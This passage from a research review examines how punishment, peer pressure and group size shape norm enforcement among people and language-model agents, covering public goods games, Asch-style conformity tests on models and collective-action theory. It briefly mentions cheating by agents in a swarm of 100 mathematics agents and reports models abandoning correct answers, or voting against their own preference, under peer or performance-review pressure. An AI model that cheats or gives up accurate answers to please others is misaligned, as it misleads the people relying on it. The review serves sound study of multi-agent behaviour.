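Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tried two starting mixes of strategies. In both, the reluctant cooperators disappeared when the prompt set the punisher's loss at 1 point and the punished agent's loss at 3 or 6. When the model chose the amounts, the reluctant cooperators took over instead, in one case by the second meal. The researchers infer that the model chose penalties too small to deter anyone, which means that s was too low to meet the compliance condition.

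Each of the six simulations ran only once, and a formula determined which agents changed strategy. The prompts also specified whom to punish. The results therefore show that Llama 3 70B can reliably carry out an enforcement strategy, and that Boyd and Richerson's argument holds when the model does so. They provide little evidence about whether language-model agents would choose to punish free-riders.

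The agents had more freedom in a donor game that Vallinder and Hughes studied in 2025. In a donor game, one agent decides how much to give another, and the recipient gains more than the donor loses. As Anagnou and Salge describe the study, twelve copies of one model played for twelve rounds, each following a one-sentence strategy it had written for itself. The higher-scoring half then survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten such generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o, while runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed.

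When Vallinder and Hughes added costly punishment, the Claude agents used it sparingly and scored somewhat higher, whereas the Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. The Claude result is probably the best evidence here that language-model agents can benefit from unscripted costly punishment. Both models played under the same rules, so the contrast probably reflects differences between them, although runs of the same model also varied.

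### Personas and the willingness to punish

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, studied third-party punishment, in which the punisher is a bystander who has lost nothing. They adapted a 2016 experiment on humans for agents running GPT-4o. One player has $10 and could share it with a second, but the program always makes the first player keep it all. A bystander can then pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. Next, a fourth agent decides how much money to entrust to the bystander.

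In the basic version, every bystander punished. People vary much more, so Cross and colleagues gave each agent a persona with a demographic background and personality traits. Each agent also described its approach to fairness versus maximising its own payoff before deciding. With personas, 64.8 per cent of bystanders punished when the fourth agent would learn of their decision, and 48.9 per cent when it would stay private.

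Cross and colleagues attribute the gap of 16 percentage points between the public and private versions to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remained in private to an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness. The second claim goes too far, because the private rate depends heavily on the mix of personas the researchers supplied. The same model punished every time without personas and much less often with them. The gap is more informative, because it shows that the agents took account of who would find out.

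The experiment also bears on second-order free-riding, since punishing could pay for itself if it attracts trust. The fourth agent entrusted an average of 50 per cent of its money to bystanders who had punished and 41 per cent to those who hadn't, as long as the prompt first had it consider what kind of person it was dealing with. The experimenter tripled whatever it sent, so if the fourth agent also started with $10, punishers received about $2.70 more than non-punishers. But punishers returned a larger share, so both kinds of bystander ended the second stage with about $6.75, and the extra trust did not make up for the $2 that punishers had already spent.

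In a second experiment, Cross and colleagues used a public goods game in which the sanction was exclusion. Agents changed partners every round and could send a note about one group member to that member's future partners. In one version, they could also vote to exclude a member for a round, in which it earned nothing. The notes alone raised contributions. The option to exclude raised them further only when the prompt had agents consider how to maximise their long-term earnings. With that prompt, contributions in the version without sanctions declined from round to round, as they do among people. GPT-4o agents can evidently respond to sanctions as people do, but in this experiment they did so fully only when the prompt drew their attention to their own payoffs.

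### Rules that agents write and rules that a search finds

*Internal vs. External* compared groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents that proposed and voted on rules every ten rounds with groups that received rules from an evolutionary search. In the search, a language model repeatedly rewrote a set of rules, and a program kept the versions that scored best in simulation. The agents played a public goods game in which each received 10 tokens a round and the program multiplied the pot by 1.5. An agent could punish another by spending 1 token to take 3 from it. Every ten rounds, an overseer removed the poorest agent.

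Under the three rules the search found for this game, agents had to contribute all 10 tokens every round, spend one token on punishing a player who contributed less, and announce that they would contribute fully. Groups with these rules scored 0.472 on an index of wealth, survival and lack of conflict, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.336 for groups with none. The paper attributes much of the gap to punishment. It says the agents left peer punishment out of their own rules because a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its members.

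The agents' rules do not support this explanation. In 29 of the 30 deliberation runs, they adopted penalties for members who fell short. They only avoided rules under which one member would pay to punish another. (No part of the program carried out the penalties they did adopt, so these had no force beyond their wording.)

The comparison also favoured the search, whose instructions described the punishment option and its cost. The deliberating agents had read about the option while playing, but the prompt that asked them for new rules did not mention it. Only ten of the 30 runs used the public goods game, the only game with an explicit option to punish. The paper's table counts rules that groups adopted, so it would not show proposals that the others voted down.

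It is also doubtful that punishment produced the higher scores. The appendix defines conflict in the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment and reports zero for every run, so by that definition no agent ever used the punishment rule. The threat alone may have deterred free-riding, or the agents may have contributed 10 tokens because the first rule told them to.

A variation on the game favours the second possibility. The researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value, and kept the evolved rules unchanged. Only three agents were left by the last ten rounds. An agent would have gained 7.5 tokens by keeping its 10 instead of contributing them, and the other two could have taken away at most 6 under the punishment rule. Yet the reported wealth implies that the agents kept contributing almost everything. Obedience to a written rule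 explains this better than deterrence does. A direct test would be to give agents the evolved rules without the one about punishment.

### Recall, prompts and newer models

Public goods games with punishment are among the best-known experiments in economics, so language models have probably encountered many descriptions of them in training. An agent might therefore punish free-riders because participants do so in published accounts. Anagnou and Salge warn that a model is likely to recognise the public goods game when the prompt names it, as the prompt in *Internal vs. External* does. Teo called the game only a "4-person decision task", but kept the familiar 20 tokens and return of 0.4.

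Simple recall of the famous result cannot explain the failures, because agents that reproduced it would have contributed more when punishment was available. Recall is a more serious concern for the study of third-party punishment. GPT-4o could have learned about the 2016 experiment in training, and even the private version was not entirely new, because researchers had published work on anonymous punishment in 2020.

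*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tested for recall by changing the payoffs of familiar games. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so rejecting a low offer is a form of costly punishment. People tend to reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so a responder interested only in points would reject any offer below 40.

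Only R1-Distill's threshold for rejecting offers matched the new payoffs. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the usual human threshold better than it fits the payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. The agents therefore differ in whether they follow the payoffs, a remembered pattern or neither. A similar test for the public goods game would make punishment cost the punisher more points than the target loses, and check whether agents still punish.

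Details of the prompt can affect cooperation as much as the payoffs do. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered that model's cooperation by 99 points. Results from a single model and a single prompt are therefore a weak basis for claims about language-model agents in general.

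None of these studies included the leading models of late 2026, and stronger models will not necessarily punish more effectively. Teo cites a comparison of 25 models in which capable models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. The Qwen 2.5 agents did not do this. If agents extend that reasoning back to the first round and care only about their own payoffs, they will neither punish nor contribute. Standard theory predicted the same for people, but wrongly.

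## How many punishing peers it takes to change one agent's behaviour

According to the compliance condition, eight punishing peers deter an agent eight times as strongly as one does. This follows if the sanctions are fines, because fines add up. It is much less certain if the sanctions are reproaches, or if an agent reacts to the number of its critics as well as to how much they take away. To test this, an experimenter has to vary only the number of peers who react, keeping the group and the deviator's options fixed.

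### Three response curves

In the earlier example, the gain is 6 points and each peer has an even chance of taking away 3. Each additional peer therefore raises the expected penalty by 1.5 points, and the agent complies once there are four peers.

The psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a different curve in 1981, in a general theory of how people influence one another. If m is the impact of one person, the impact of k people on a single target is

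$$I = m k^{t}, \qquad 0 < t < 1$$

The value of m depends on a person's strength, such as their status, and on how close they are to the target. Because t is below 1, each additional person adds less than the one before. If t is one half, four people have twice the impact of one, and nine have three times the impact.

The third possibility is a threshold, where the agent ignores its critics until a certain number have joined in, say five, and then gives way completely. The table compares the three curves, treating social impact as if it could be measured in points.

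| Punishing peers | Added penalties | Diminishing influence (t = ½) | Threshold of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points: deviates | 1.5 points: deviates | Deviates |
| 3 | 4.5 points: deviates | 2.6 points: deviates | Deviates |
| 8 | 12 points: complies | 4.2 points: deviates | Complies |

How much each additional peer adds probably depends on the sanction. Fines add up, because the eighth removes 3 points, the same as the first. Each further criticism probably adds less, since the eighth critic seldom tells the target anything new. Exclusion can also have diminishing returns if any one peer can shut the agent out, because more peers only raise the chance that at least one will. If each peer independently has a 50 per cent chance of excluding the agent, the chance of exclusion is 50 per cent with one peer, 88 per cent with three and 99.6 per cent with eight.

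An agent that compares average payoffs changes its behaviour abruptly even when penalties add up, because the fourth peer's penalty brings the total above the gain from breaking the convention. An experimenter who saw only the jump might conclude that the agent was responding to the number of peers punishing it, whatever the size of the penalties. Changing the fine or the gain would distinguish the two explanations, because it would change how many peers are needed only if the agent were comparing payoffs.

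| | Added penalties | Diminishing influence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 peers | 16 | 5 |
| Fine doubled to 6 points | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Gain doubled to 12 points | 8 | 64 | 5 |

Even for people, researchers disagree about whether influence grows roughly in proportion to the number of people exerting it or more slowly, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models and experiments. They also disagree about whether influence depends on that number or on the share of a person's contacts it represents. In a group of fixed size, the number and the share rise together, so varying k alone cannot show which one matters.

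### Punishers who wait for one another

A threshold can also come from the punishers. In most models, each punisher acts alone whenever it sees a deviation. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles argue in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010) that people usually talk first and punish only if enough others will join them.

In their model, groups of 18 form at random and stay together for 25 periods on average. The first period has three stages:

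1. Members can pay to signal that they are willing to punish.
2. Each member contributes to a common good or defects. Punishers contribute, apart from occasional lapses, if at least τ other members have signalled, and otherwise defect.
3. If enough members signalled, the punishers jointly penalise everyone who defected. If not, nobody does anything.

In later periods there are no signals, and punishers go by how many others punished the last time somebody defected.

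The penalty is the same however many punishers take part, but they lose less by imposing it as more join. With k punishers, each loses C/k<sup>a</sup>, where a is greater than 1 because a heavily outnumbered target can rarely hurt its attackers. In the main calculations, a is 2, and both C and the penalty are 1.5 times what a contributor gives up by contributing, which the table sets to 1.

| Punishers | Cost to each | Total cost |
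|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

If the group as a whole gains twice what a member contributes, a defector saves about 0.89. It therefore faces no penalty until the number of punishers reaches τ + 1, at which point the penalty clearly exceeds its gain.

This helps explain how enforcement begins, which Boyd and Richerson's earlier argument left open. A lone punisher in a group of defectors loses only what it gives up to signal. When contributions produced four times what contributors gave up, and members were about as closely related as those of hunter-gatherer bands, punishers with a threshold of up to three others could spread from very small numbers. When members were unrelated, punishers had to be fairly common already to spread. With a threshold of three others, only four of the 18 members need to punish, and groups with this threshold achieved about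 two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds made possible.

The threshold also limits second-order free-riding. If a group has exactly enough punishers, one that quits ends all punishment and loses the cooperation it benefited from, but if the group has more than enough, quitting saves money. The two effects balance when punishers make up a certain share of the population, so punishers and non-punishers coexist.

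Boyd and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the total cost of punishment falling as more members join in. If the total stays the same, punishers have to be much more common before punishment is stable. In some laboratory games, the total cost falls by accident. In Fehr and Gächter's, ten penalty points cost 30 tokens if one player assigned them all, but 18 if two players assigned five each. Teo's Qwen agents paid one token per point, so they saved nothing by acting together. Software agents can't be physically hurt, so punishing as a group gives them little protection unless a target can retaliate in some other way.

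The model may also fail if defectors can punish cooperators. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) reports that coordinated punishment no longer spreads in that case, and defectors did punish cooperators in some of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied.

### Majorities and allies in Asch's experiments

Much more research exists on how many people it takes to change somebody's stated opinion. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the others in the room were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all chose the same wrong line before the real subject spoke. Subjects gave the same wrong answer on about 32 per cent of those trials.

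Asch also varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had little effect, two led subjects to give the wrong answer about 14 per cent of the time, and three about 32 per cent. Larger majorities added little. Later theorists, including Latané, mostly held that influence keeps growing as the majority grows.

In Asch's experiments, one ally made a far greater difference than extra opponents. When one of the others gave the correct answer, conformity fell from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Latané's theory predicts some reduction, since people who stand together share the impact of the others. But with t at one half, replacing one of seven opponents with an ally reduces the impact on the subject by only about a third, whereas conformity fell by more than four fifths. Asch's subjects seem to have responded more to whether the group was unanimous than to its size.

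### Language models among scripted peers

Researchers have repeated Asch's experiment with language models many times. The model usually answers a question alone, then again after reading other participants' answers. The researchers make up these participants and write their answers.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested twelve open models with seven such peers on nine tasks, which ranged from a text version of Asch's line-matching test to logic puzzles. It counted only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. When all seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time. When one of the seven gave the correct answer instead, the models adopted the wrong answer 14.1 per cent of the time, and the difference was well within chance.

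This average combines opposite effects. Five of the twelve models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more with one ally than with none. All four models with 27 billion or more conformed less, though only by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The next table shows how often models of each size adopted the wrong answer as the number of allies grew, on the eight tasks with enough data.

| Correct peers out of seven | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
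|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3–4 billion parameters** | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| **7–14 billion** | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| **27–72 billion** | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The smaller models gave up the wrong answer mainly as the correct peers approached and then reached a majority. It is unclear why a single ally made some of them more likely to err. When the models were prompted to reason before answering, conformity with a unanimous majority halved to 6.7 per cent, and no model's conformity rose by more than 1.2 points with the first ally.

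One dissenter made more difference in a study of 23 open models, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), which used smaller groups of peers and three sets of questions.

| Peers' answers | General knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
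| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

On the general-knowledge questions, a correct peer cut conformity by about a third compared with a unanimous group. The two studies are easier to reconcile if the share of allies matters more than their number. One ally is a large part of a group of about four, but only a seventh of the group that Soffer and colleagues used. In their largest models, one ally cut conformity by about 15 per cent and two cut it by about 40 per cent. Hussain and Nielbo also excluded models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, which were the ones an ally had tended to mislead.

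When the number of wrong peers rose from one to four, conformity doubled on general knowledge and rose by half or more on the harder questions. These increases are consistent with Latané's law with an exponent t between about 0.3 and 0.5. However, two group sizes are too few to establish a curve, and conformity must eventually level off because it is measured as a percentage.

Losing unanimity doesn't always weaken a majority's influence, even on large models. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave models six peers. Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9 per cent of the time when all six agreed on an answer and 32.6 per cent when three did, with a sharp change between six and five. But in another version of the test, Qwen2 72B conformed more when five peers agreed than when all six did.

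The identity of the peers can matter as much as their number. When Soffer and colleagues assigned the model to a "Group Blue", a wrong majority of seven blue peers misled it 16.4 per cent of the time, while seven green peers misled it 4.2 per cent of the time. Such labels correspond to m in Latané's formula. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that larger groups had more influence, but that whether the prompt called the members experts mattered more.

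### Influence that levels off, and answers that nobody can sell

Newer models also conform. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, two each from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families. Each model filled the blank in a sentence a hundred times, for example in "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled". It then chose between two words (and two fillers, which it hardly ever picked), first alone and then after one, two, five or ten fictitious participants had all chosen the one it preferred less.

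If the model had often used that word itself, the share of trials in which it chose the word rose by 22 percentage points with one peer and by 49 with ten. The average shift changed by less than 3 points between five and ten peers, so it was at least 46 points with five. A power law that fits the figures for one and ten peers would give about 39. Influence therefore levelled off faster than Latané's law predicts, much as it did with Asch's subjects, though after a larger number of peers.

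How far ten peers moved the models depended heavily on which word they had chosen.

| Word that all ten peers chose | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| One the model often used itself | 49 points |
| One it had never used, with nearly the same meaning as its favourite | 30 |
| One it had never used, with a partly similar meaning | 24 |
| One it had never used, with a very different meaning | 0 |

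In the experiment, no number of agreeing peers was enough to make the model adopt an implausible answer. Peer agreement seems to work only for answers that are already plausible to the model, whereas punishment can in theory enforce almost any behaviour.

Older models sometimes behaved more as a threshold would predict. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked models yes-or-no questions about subjects such as green energy and told them what percentage of their peers disagreed. The chance that a model changed its answer followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini did so when a minority disagreed. The models were evidently responding to the reported percentage rather than counting peers, because the prompt didn't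 list individual answers, and the published example had 75 per cent of ten peers disagreeing, which isn't a whole number of peers.

In YS's scenarios, agents conformed no more under strong pressure than under weak pressure. Some prompts attributed a proposal to a few people who had mentioned it casually, and others to a mandate from the top. Average conformity stayed between 80 and 88 per cent at every level of authority. If these agents had a threshold, even the weakest pressure tested was enough to reach it.

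### Votes that others can see

None of these models had anything to lose by disagreeing. Bajaj and Tiganj make the same point about their own experiment, and conclude that models may simply treat expert opinion as strong evidence. Psychologists call this informational influence, in which people follow others because they may be right, and distinguish it from normative influence, in which people follow others to be accepted or to avoid rejection. Only normative influence is much like a response to sanctions.

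Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to separate the two. They told six models that a meeting of 20 participants had to decide by majority vote whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues favoured the other. In one version the ballot was secret, and in another everyone would see who had voted for what. The colleagues' opinions were equally informative in both versions, so any difference in how the models voted should come from the vote being public.

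| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The vote is public, not secret | 4 of 6 |
| A performance review will take the public vote into account | 5 of 6 |
| The same colleagues will go on working together | 4 of 6 |
| The colleagues have seen the room and noted its colours | 5 of 6 |

GPT-5.1 barely responded to a public vote but responded strongly to the performance review. The smaller of the two Llama models never responded to anything. The larger one always conformed when the vote was public, so it could not conform more if the relationship continued. Making the vote public and making the colleagues better informed also changed the larger model's early layers in different directions, which gives some support to the idea that the two kinds of conformity work differently inside the model.

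These results bear more directly on enforcement than wrong answers about line lengths do, because they suggest that models take account of being seen and judged. But the results are fragile, because every prompt concerned fruit and five of the models ran at or near a temperature of zero, where a model gives almost the same reply every time. For those models, the 120 repetitions of each prompt may amount to little more than one observation.

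The prompts also left the model to infer that disagreement would harm its review, and the model was never penalised. Bito et al. compared public and secret votes when the model had four colleagues. Repeating both versions with one, three and eight colleagues would show how much the effect of the number of colleagues depends on the vote being public.

A curve showing how conformity changes with the number of peers would be a poor guide to punishment. A dissenter who gives the correct answer supplies evidence, which may change a model's answer whatever the majority does. But if a peer declines to fine a deviator, the deviator faces one fewer fine, which makes no difference as long as the remaining fines still outweigh the gain from deviating.

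### Peer pressure without peers

A more basic reason to distrust the conformity experiments is that adding peers to a prompt also repeats an answer, as Hu and Qu (2026) point out in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They asked six open models with up to 9 billion parameters a question, then asked it again after inserting six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer. In one version, the lines said only "The answer is B", without attributing it to anyone. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer.

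| What came between the two questions | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six wrong assertions, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same assertions from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Hedged remarks by named people | 66.8% |
| Assertions by a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Labelling the lines as people's answers made them less persuasive than leaving them unattributed. Paraphrases worked nearly as well as exact repetition. The effect almost vanished when the lines asserted an option that did not exist, so the models were not simply copying whatever letter they saw.

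Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines from one to six, either repeating one line or attributing each to a different person. Repeating a line could persuade a model more than adding speakers did. If a model's behaviour changes more as peers are added, the cause may therefore be the extra lines of text rather than the extra peers.

An unattributed "The answer is B" is not entirely neutral, since a model may take it for an answer key or an instruction from the user. All six models are also small, and nobody has reported the same control for the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 models. Until someone does, it is unsafe to assume that eight critics influence a language model more than a single agent that posts the same reproach eight times.

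### An experiment that varied the number of punishers

At least one experiment has varied the number of punishers directly, with people as the targets. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Punishment as a Norm-Signalling Tool*, put each human subject in a public goods game with three virtual players, without revealing that they were virtual. After ten rounds, none, one, two or three of these players began to punish the subject for not contributing. Punishment always reduced the subject's payoff for the round to zero, however many players punished.

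Subjects cooperated most when three players punished them, though losing everything to one player should matter just as much to someone who cares only about money. Cooperation collapsed when nobody punished and rose above its earlier level in all the other conditions. The researchers suggest that subjects may see a single punisher as acting out of self-interest, but three as defending a rule. The journal version, *The Norm-Signaling Effects of Group Punishment*, gives the same explanation, that group punishment shows people what the norm is.

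This is the clearest evidence that the number of punishers can matter apart from the size of the penalty. But it doesn't quite rule out that players were responding to the expected penalty. Even when the penalty is the same size, a player punished by three others may think punishment is almost certain next time, while a player punished by one might hope that the punisher will stop. The short report also gives no sample size or significance test for the differences.

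Villatoro and colleagues repeated the experiment with two kinds of artificial agent. Agents with built-in rules for recognising norms behaved much like the human subjects, but the number of punishers affected them less. Agents that learned only from their payoffs cooperated nearly as much as people did when three players punished them. The published comparison includes these agents only in that condition, so it doesn't show whether they ignored the number of punishers, as expected.

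No published experiment appears to have varied the number of punishers with language-model agents. The newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' experiment always faced two enforcers. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents played a game in which only a manager could punish, so there was always one punisher. The prompts varied whether everyone saw the punishment, only the target saw it, or the target lost tokens without learning who was responsible.

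### Controls for a test on language models

Such an experiment could put one tested agent in a group with nine scripted peers. All nine would comply with the norm in every condition, so that the agent always saw the same majority. The number who punished the agent would be the only difference between conditions, at zero, one, three, five or eight. The other peers would post neutral remarks of about the same length as the punishments, so that the prompt would not grow with the number of punishers.

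Some runs should keep the fine per peer constant and others the total fine, as Villatoro and colleagues did. If only the total matters, adding peers will have no effect when the total is constant. Varying the gain from deviation as well would help to show whether the agent responds to the total penalty or to the number of punishers. The prompt should state how likely each peer is to punish, or the agent may infer it from how many punished before.

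A test of criticism needs to compare eight peers who each object once with one peer who objects eight times. A further version, following Hu and Qu, would present the same words with no speaker. The equivalent for fines is to have the program deduct the points without mentioning peers. Some agents should also be fined at random, regardless of what they did, because an agent that becomes more cautious after any loss could appear to have learned the norm.

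The experimenter would then have to find out why an agent had complied. If it was avoiding a penalty, it should deviate again when told that nobody will see or punish its next move. If it still complies, the nine peers could switch to a different practice, and an agent that merely follows others would switch with them. To test whether the agent understood the rule, the experimenter would need a new case that the rule covers but for which no peer had ever sanctioned anyone.

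These experiments need many runs, with varied wording and a temperature well above zero. If an agent deviates 30 per cent of the time with one number of critics and 20 per cent of the time with another, an experimenter needs about 290 independent runs per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

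## How the size of the whole group affects enforcement

Group size, n, affects compliance only by changing the quantities in the compliance condition k × p × s ≥ b, and some of these changes work against each other. A larger group may have more peers who punish, but each of them is less likely to notice a given deviation, less able to recognise the deviator later, and more inclined to leave punishment to others.

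### More punishers and thinner monitoring

Suppose more players join the four-player public goods game and the multiplier stays at 1.6, so full contribution still leaves everyone with 32 tokens. As the group grows, each player gets back a smaller share of its own contribution and so gains more by keeping all 20 tokens. The table compares this gain, which can never exceed 20 tokens, with the total penalty when each member who sees the deviation imposes a fine of 5 tokens.

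| Group size | Gain from keeping everything | Penalty if all others see it | Penalty if three see it | Penalty if four see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 15 | 15 | – |
| 7 | 15.4 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 16.8 | 45 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 495 | 15 | 20 |

If everyone sees everything, the penalty for breaking the norm soon far exceeds the gain as the group grows. With only three watchers per player, the norm holds in groups of up to six and fails in larger ones. With four, it holds at any size. The number of watchers each member needs therefore doesn't keep growing with the group, but a large group must ensure that every member has a few. Small groups manage this with almost no effort, but in DeepMind's swarm of 100 mathematics agents, 62 never noticed the cheating.

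Players also have less reason to punish as the group grows. A player that withholds its 20 tokens costs each of the others 8 tokens in a group of four, but only 0.32 in a group of 100. If punishing costs 1 token and gets the deviator to contribute, the punisher recovers that token within one round in the small group and needs four rounds in the large one.

Larger groups make agents more anonymous, which weakens enforcement that depends on reputation. If agents meet in random pairs and remember their last five encounters, an agent in a group of 24 has about a 20 per cent chance of remembering its current partner. In a group of 200, the chance is 2.5 per cent, so a deviator can usually find a partner that knows nothing about it. A shared record of past behaviour solves this problem at any group size, as long as deviators can't change their names.

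### The volunteer's dilemma

Sometimes one punisher is enough to stop a deviator. Every witness then benefits if someone acts, but each would prefer that someone else do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma.

Let x be the cost of acting divided by the benefit each witness receives, w the number of witnesses, and q the chance that any one of them waits. If the witnesses cannot agree on who should act, and all behave alike, there is an equilibrium in which each acts at random with the same probability. A witness has no reason to prefer acting or waiting when the chance that all the others wait is exactly x. This gives

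$$q^{\,w-1} = x, \qquad P(\text{nobody acts}) = q^{\,w} = x^{\,w/(w-1)}$$

The table shows the results when punishing costs a quarter of the benefit, so that x is 0.25.

| Witnesses | Chance that each one acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 1.5 | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 1.4 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.4 | 25% |

Adding witnesses produces no extra punishment in this model, because each one becomes less willing to act. In the compliance condition, k rises and p falls, and their product hardly changes. The chance that nobody acts rises with the number of witnesses, but it can never exceed x, and most of the increase happens between two witnesses and ten.

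The result depends on witnesses taking one another into account. If each acts half the time regardless of who else is present, the chance that nobody acts falls from 25 per cent with two witnesses to 0.1 per cent with ten. Language-model agents could behave in either way. They could also all punish or all do nothing, because copies of one model that read the same text at a low temperature will tend to choose alike.

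A group can also avoid the dilemma by deciding in advance whose turn it is.

### Olson's pessimism and the peer-discipline model

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to fail to provide things that all their members want. Each member receives only a tiny share of what its own effort produces, so a self-interested member does nothing unless coerced or privately rewarded. Olson thought social pressure could get members to contribute only in groups small enough for them to know one another.

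Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, show that peer punishment can work in a group of any size if each member has somebody to watch. In their basic model, members form a circle, and after everyone has decided whether to contribute, each member can audit one neighbour. The audit gives an imperfect signal of what the neighbour did, and the auditor punishes the neighbour if the signal is bad. Another round may then follow, in which members check whether their neighbours carried out the previous audits. Because a further round is always possible, an auditor that shirks risks punishment. This discourages second-order free-riding even if nobody enjoys punishing.

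Each contributor gives up 1 unit and produces s units, which all n members of the group share equally, so a member who shirks gains 1 − s/n. As in the public goods game above, this gain never exceeds 1, so a penalty large enough to deter a gain of 1 will deter shirking in a group of any size. The remaining question is whether cooperation is worth the effort of policing it.

Suppose that an audit gives a bad signal for 10 per cent of members who complied and 60 per cent of those who didn't, that the punishment lowers its target's payoff by at least 2, and that the loss from auditing is a tenth of the loss from punishment. By Levine and Modica's formula, policing then lowers the average payoff in a very large group by 0.5, partly because auditors sometimes punish members who complied. A group of any size can sustain full cooperation if it leaves each member 0.6 better off before that loss,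 but only groups of up to seven can if it leaves each member 0.4 better off.

Whether Olson was right depends on how the benefit changes as the group grows. Levine and Modica hold the benefit per member constant, as when farm lobbies in countries of different sizes each seek subsidies for their own members. In 2010, farm subsidies were 20 per cent of the value of output in the European Union and 16 per cent in Canada, although the Union was more than ten times as large. Two cases are thin evidence, however. Olson's pessimism about large groups fits better when groups compete for a fixed prize. The few farmers in a country each gain a lot from subsidies, while the many other citizens each lose a little, so only the farmers find it worthwhile to discipline their own members.

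In their model, Levine and Modica also explicitly assume that monitoring does not get worse as the group grows, because auditors remain close to the members they audit. A designer of software agents could arrange this by assigning each agent another agent's logs to inspect, but nobody makes such assignments on an open forum. Discipline also requires that members find it difficult to meet again and cancel the audits, since the whole group would gain by cancelling them once everyone has contributed. This condition may be harder for software to meet, because agents that can hold a vote in seconds might vote to cancel the audits.

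For *Punishing Free-Riders* (2007), the economist Jeffrey Carpenter ran a public goods experiment with human players, separately varying the size of the group and how many of the others each player could monitor. Larger groups contributed no less than smaller ones, because punishment did not fall appreciably as groups grew. Contributions fell when players could monitor fewer of the others. This supports the idea that the main danger in a larger group is that each member monitors too little of it, though laboratory groups are far too small to show what happens among thousands.

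### Language-model populations that cannot punish

Unlike Carpenter's players and the members in Levine and Modica's model, the agents in the main studies of large language-model populations cannot punish one another. Ashery and colleagues used the naming game, in which the program takes points from both partners after a mismatch. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game. There is no penalty for disagreeing in the majority-following game that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) introduced in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, or in the follow-up by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*.

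| Study | Group sizes | What an agent sees | Cost of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | 24 to 200 | Its own last five encounters, in most runs | 50 points for each partner |
| Flint and colleagues | 2 to about 10,000, simulated | Its own last five encounters | 50 points for each partner |
| De Marzo and colleagues (2024) | 10 to 1,000 | Every other agent's current choice | None |
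| De Marzo and colleagues (2026) | 50, with checks from 20 to 500 | Every other agent's current choice | None |

These coordination studies can show which behaviour a large population is likely to settle on and how easily that behaviour changes, but not whether members of a larger group would punish more or less. Conventions last in these populations because agents follow others or, in the naming game, because mismatches lose points.

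### Committed minorities in the naming game

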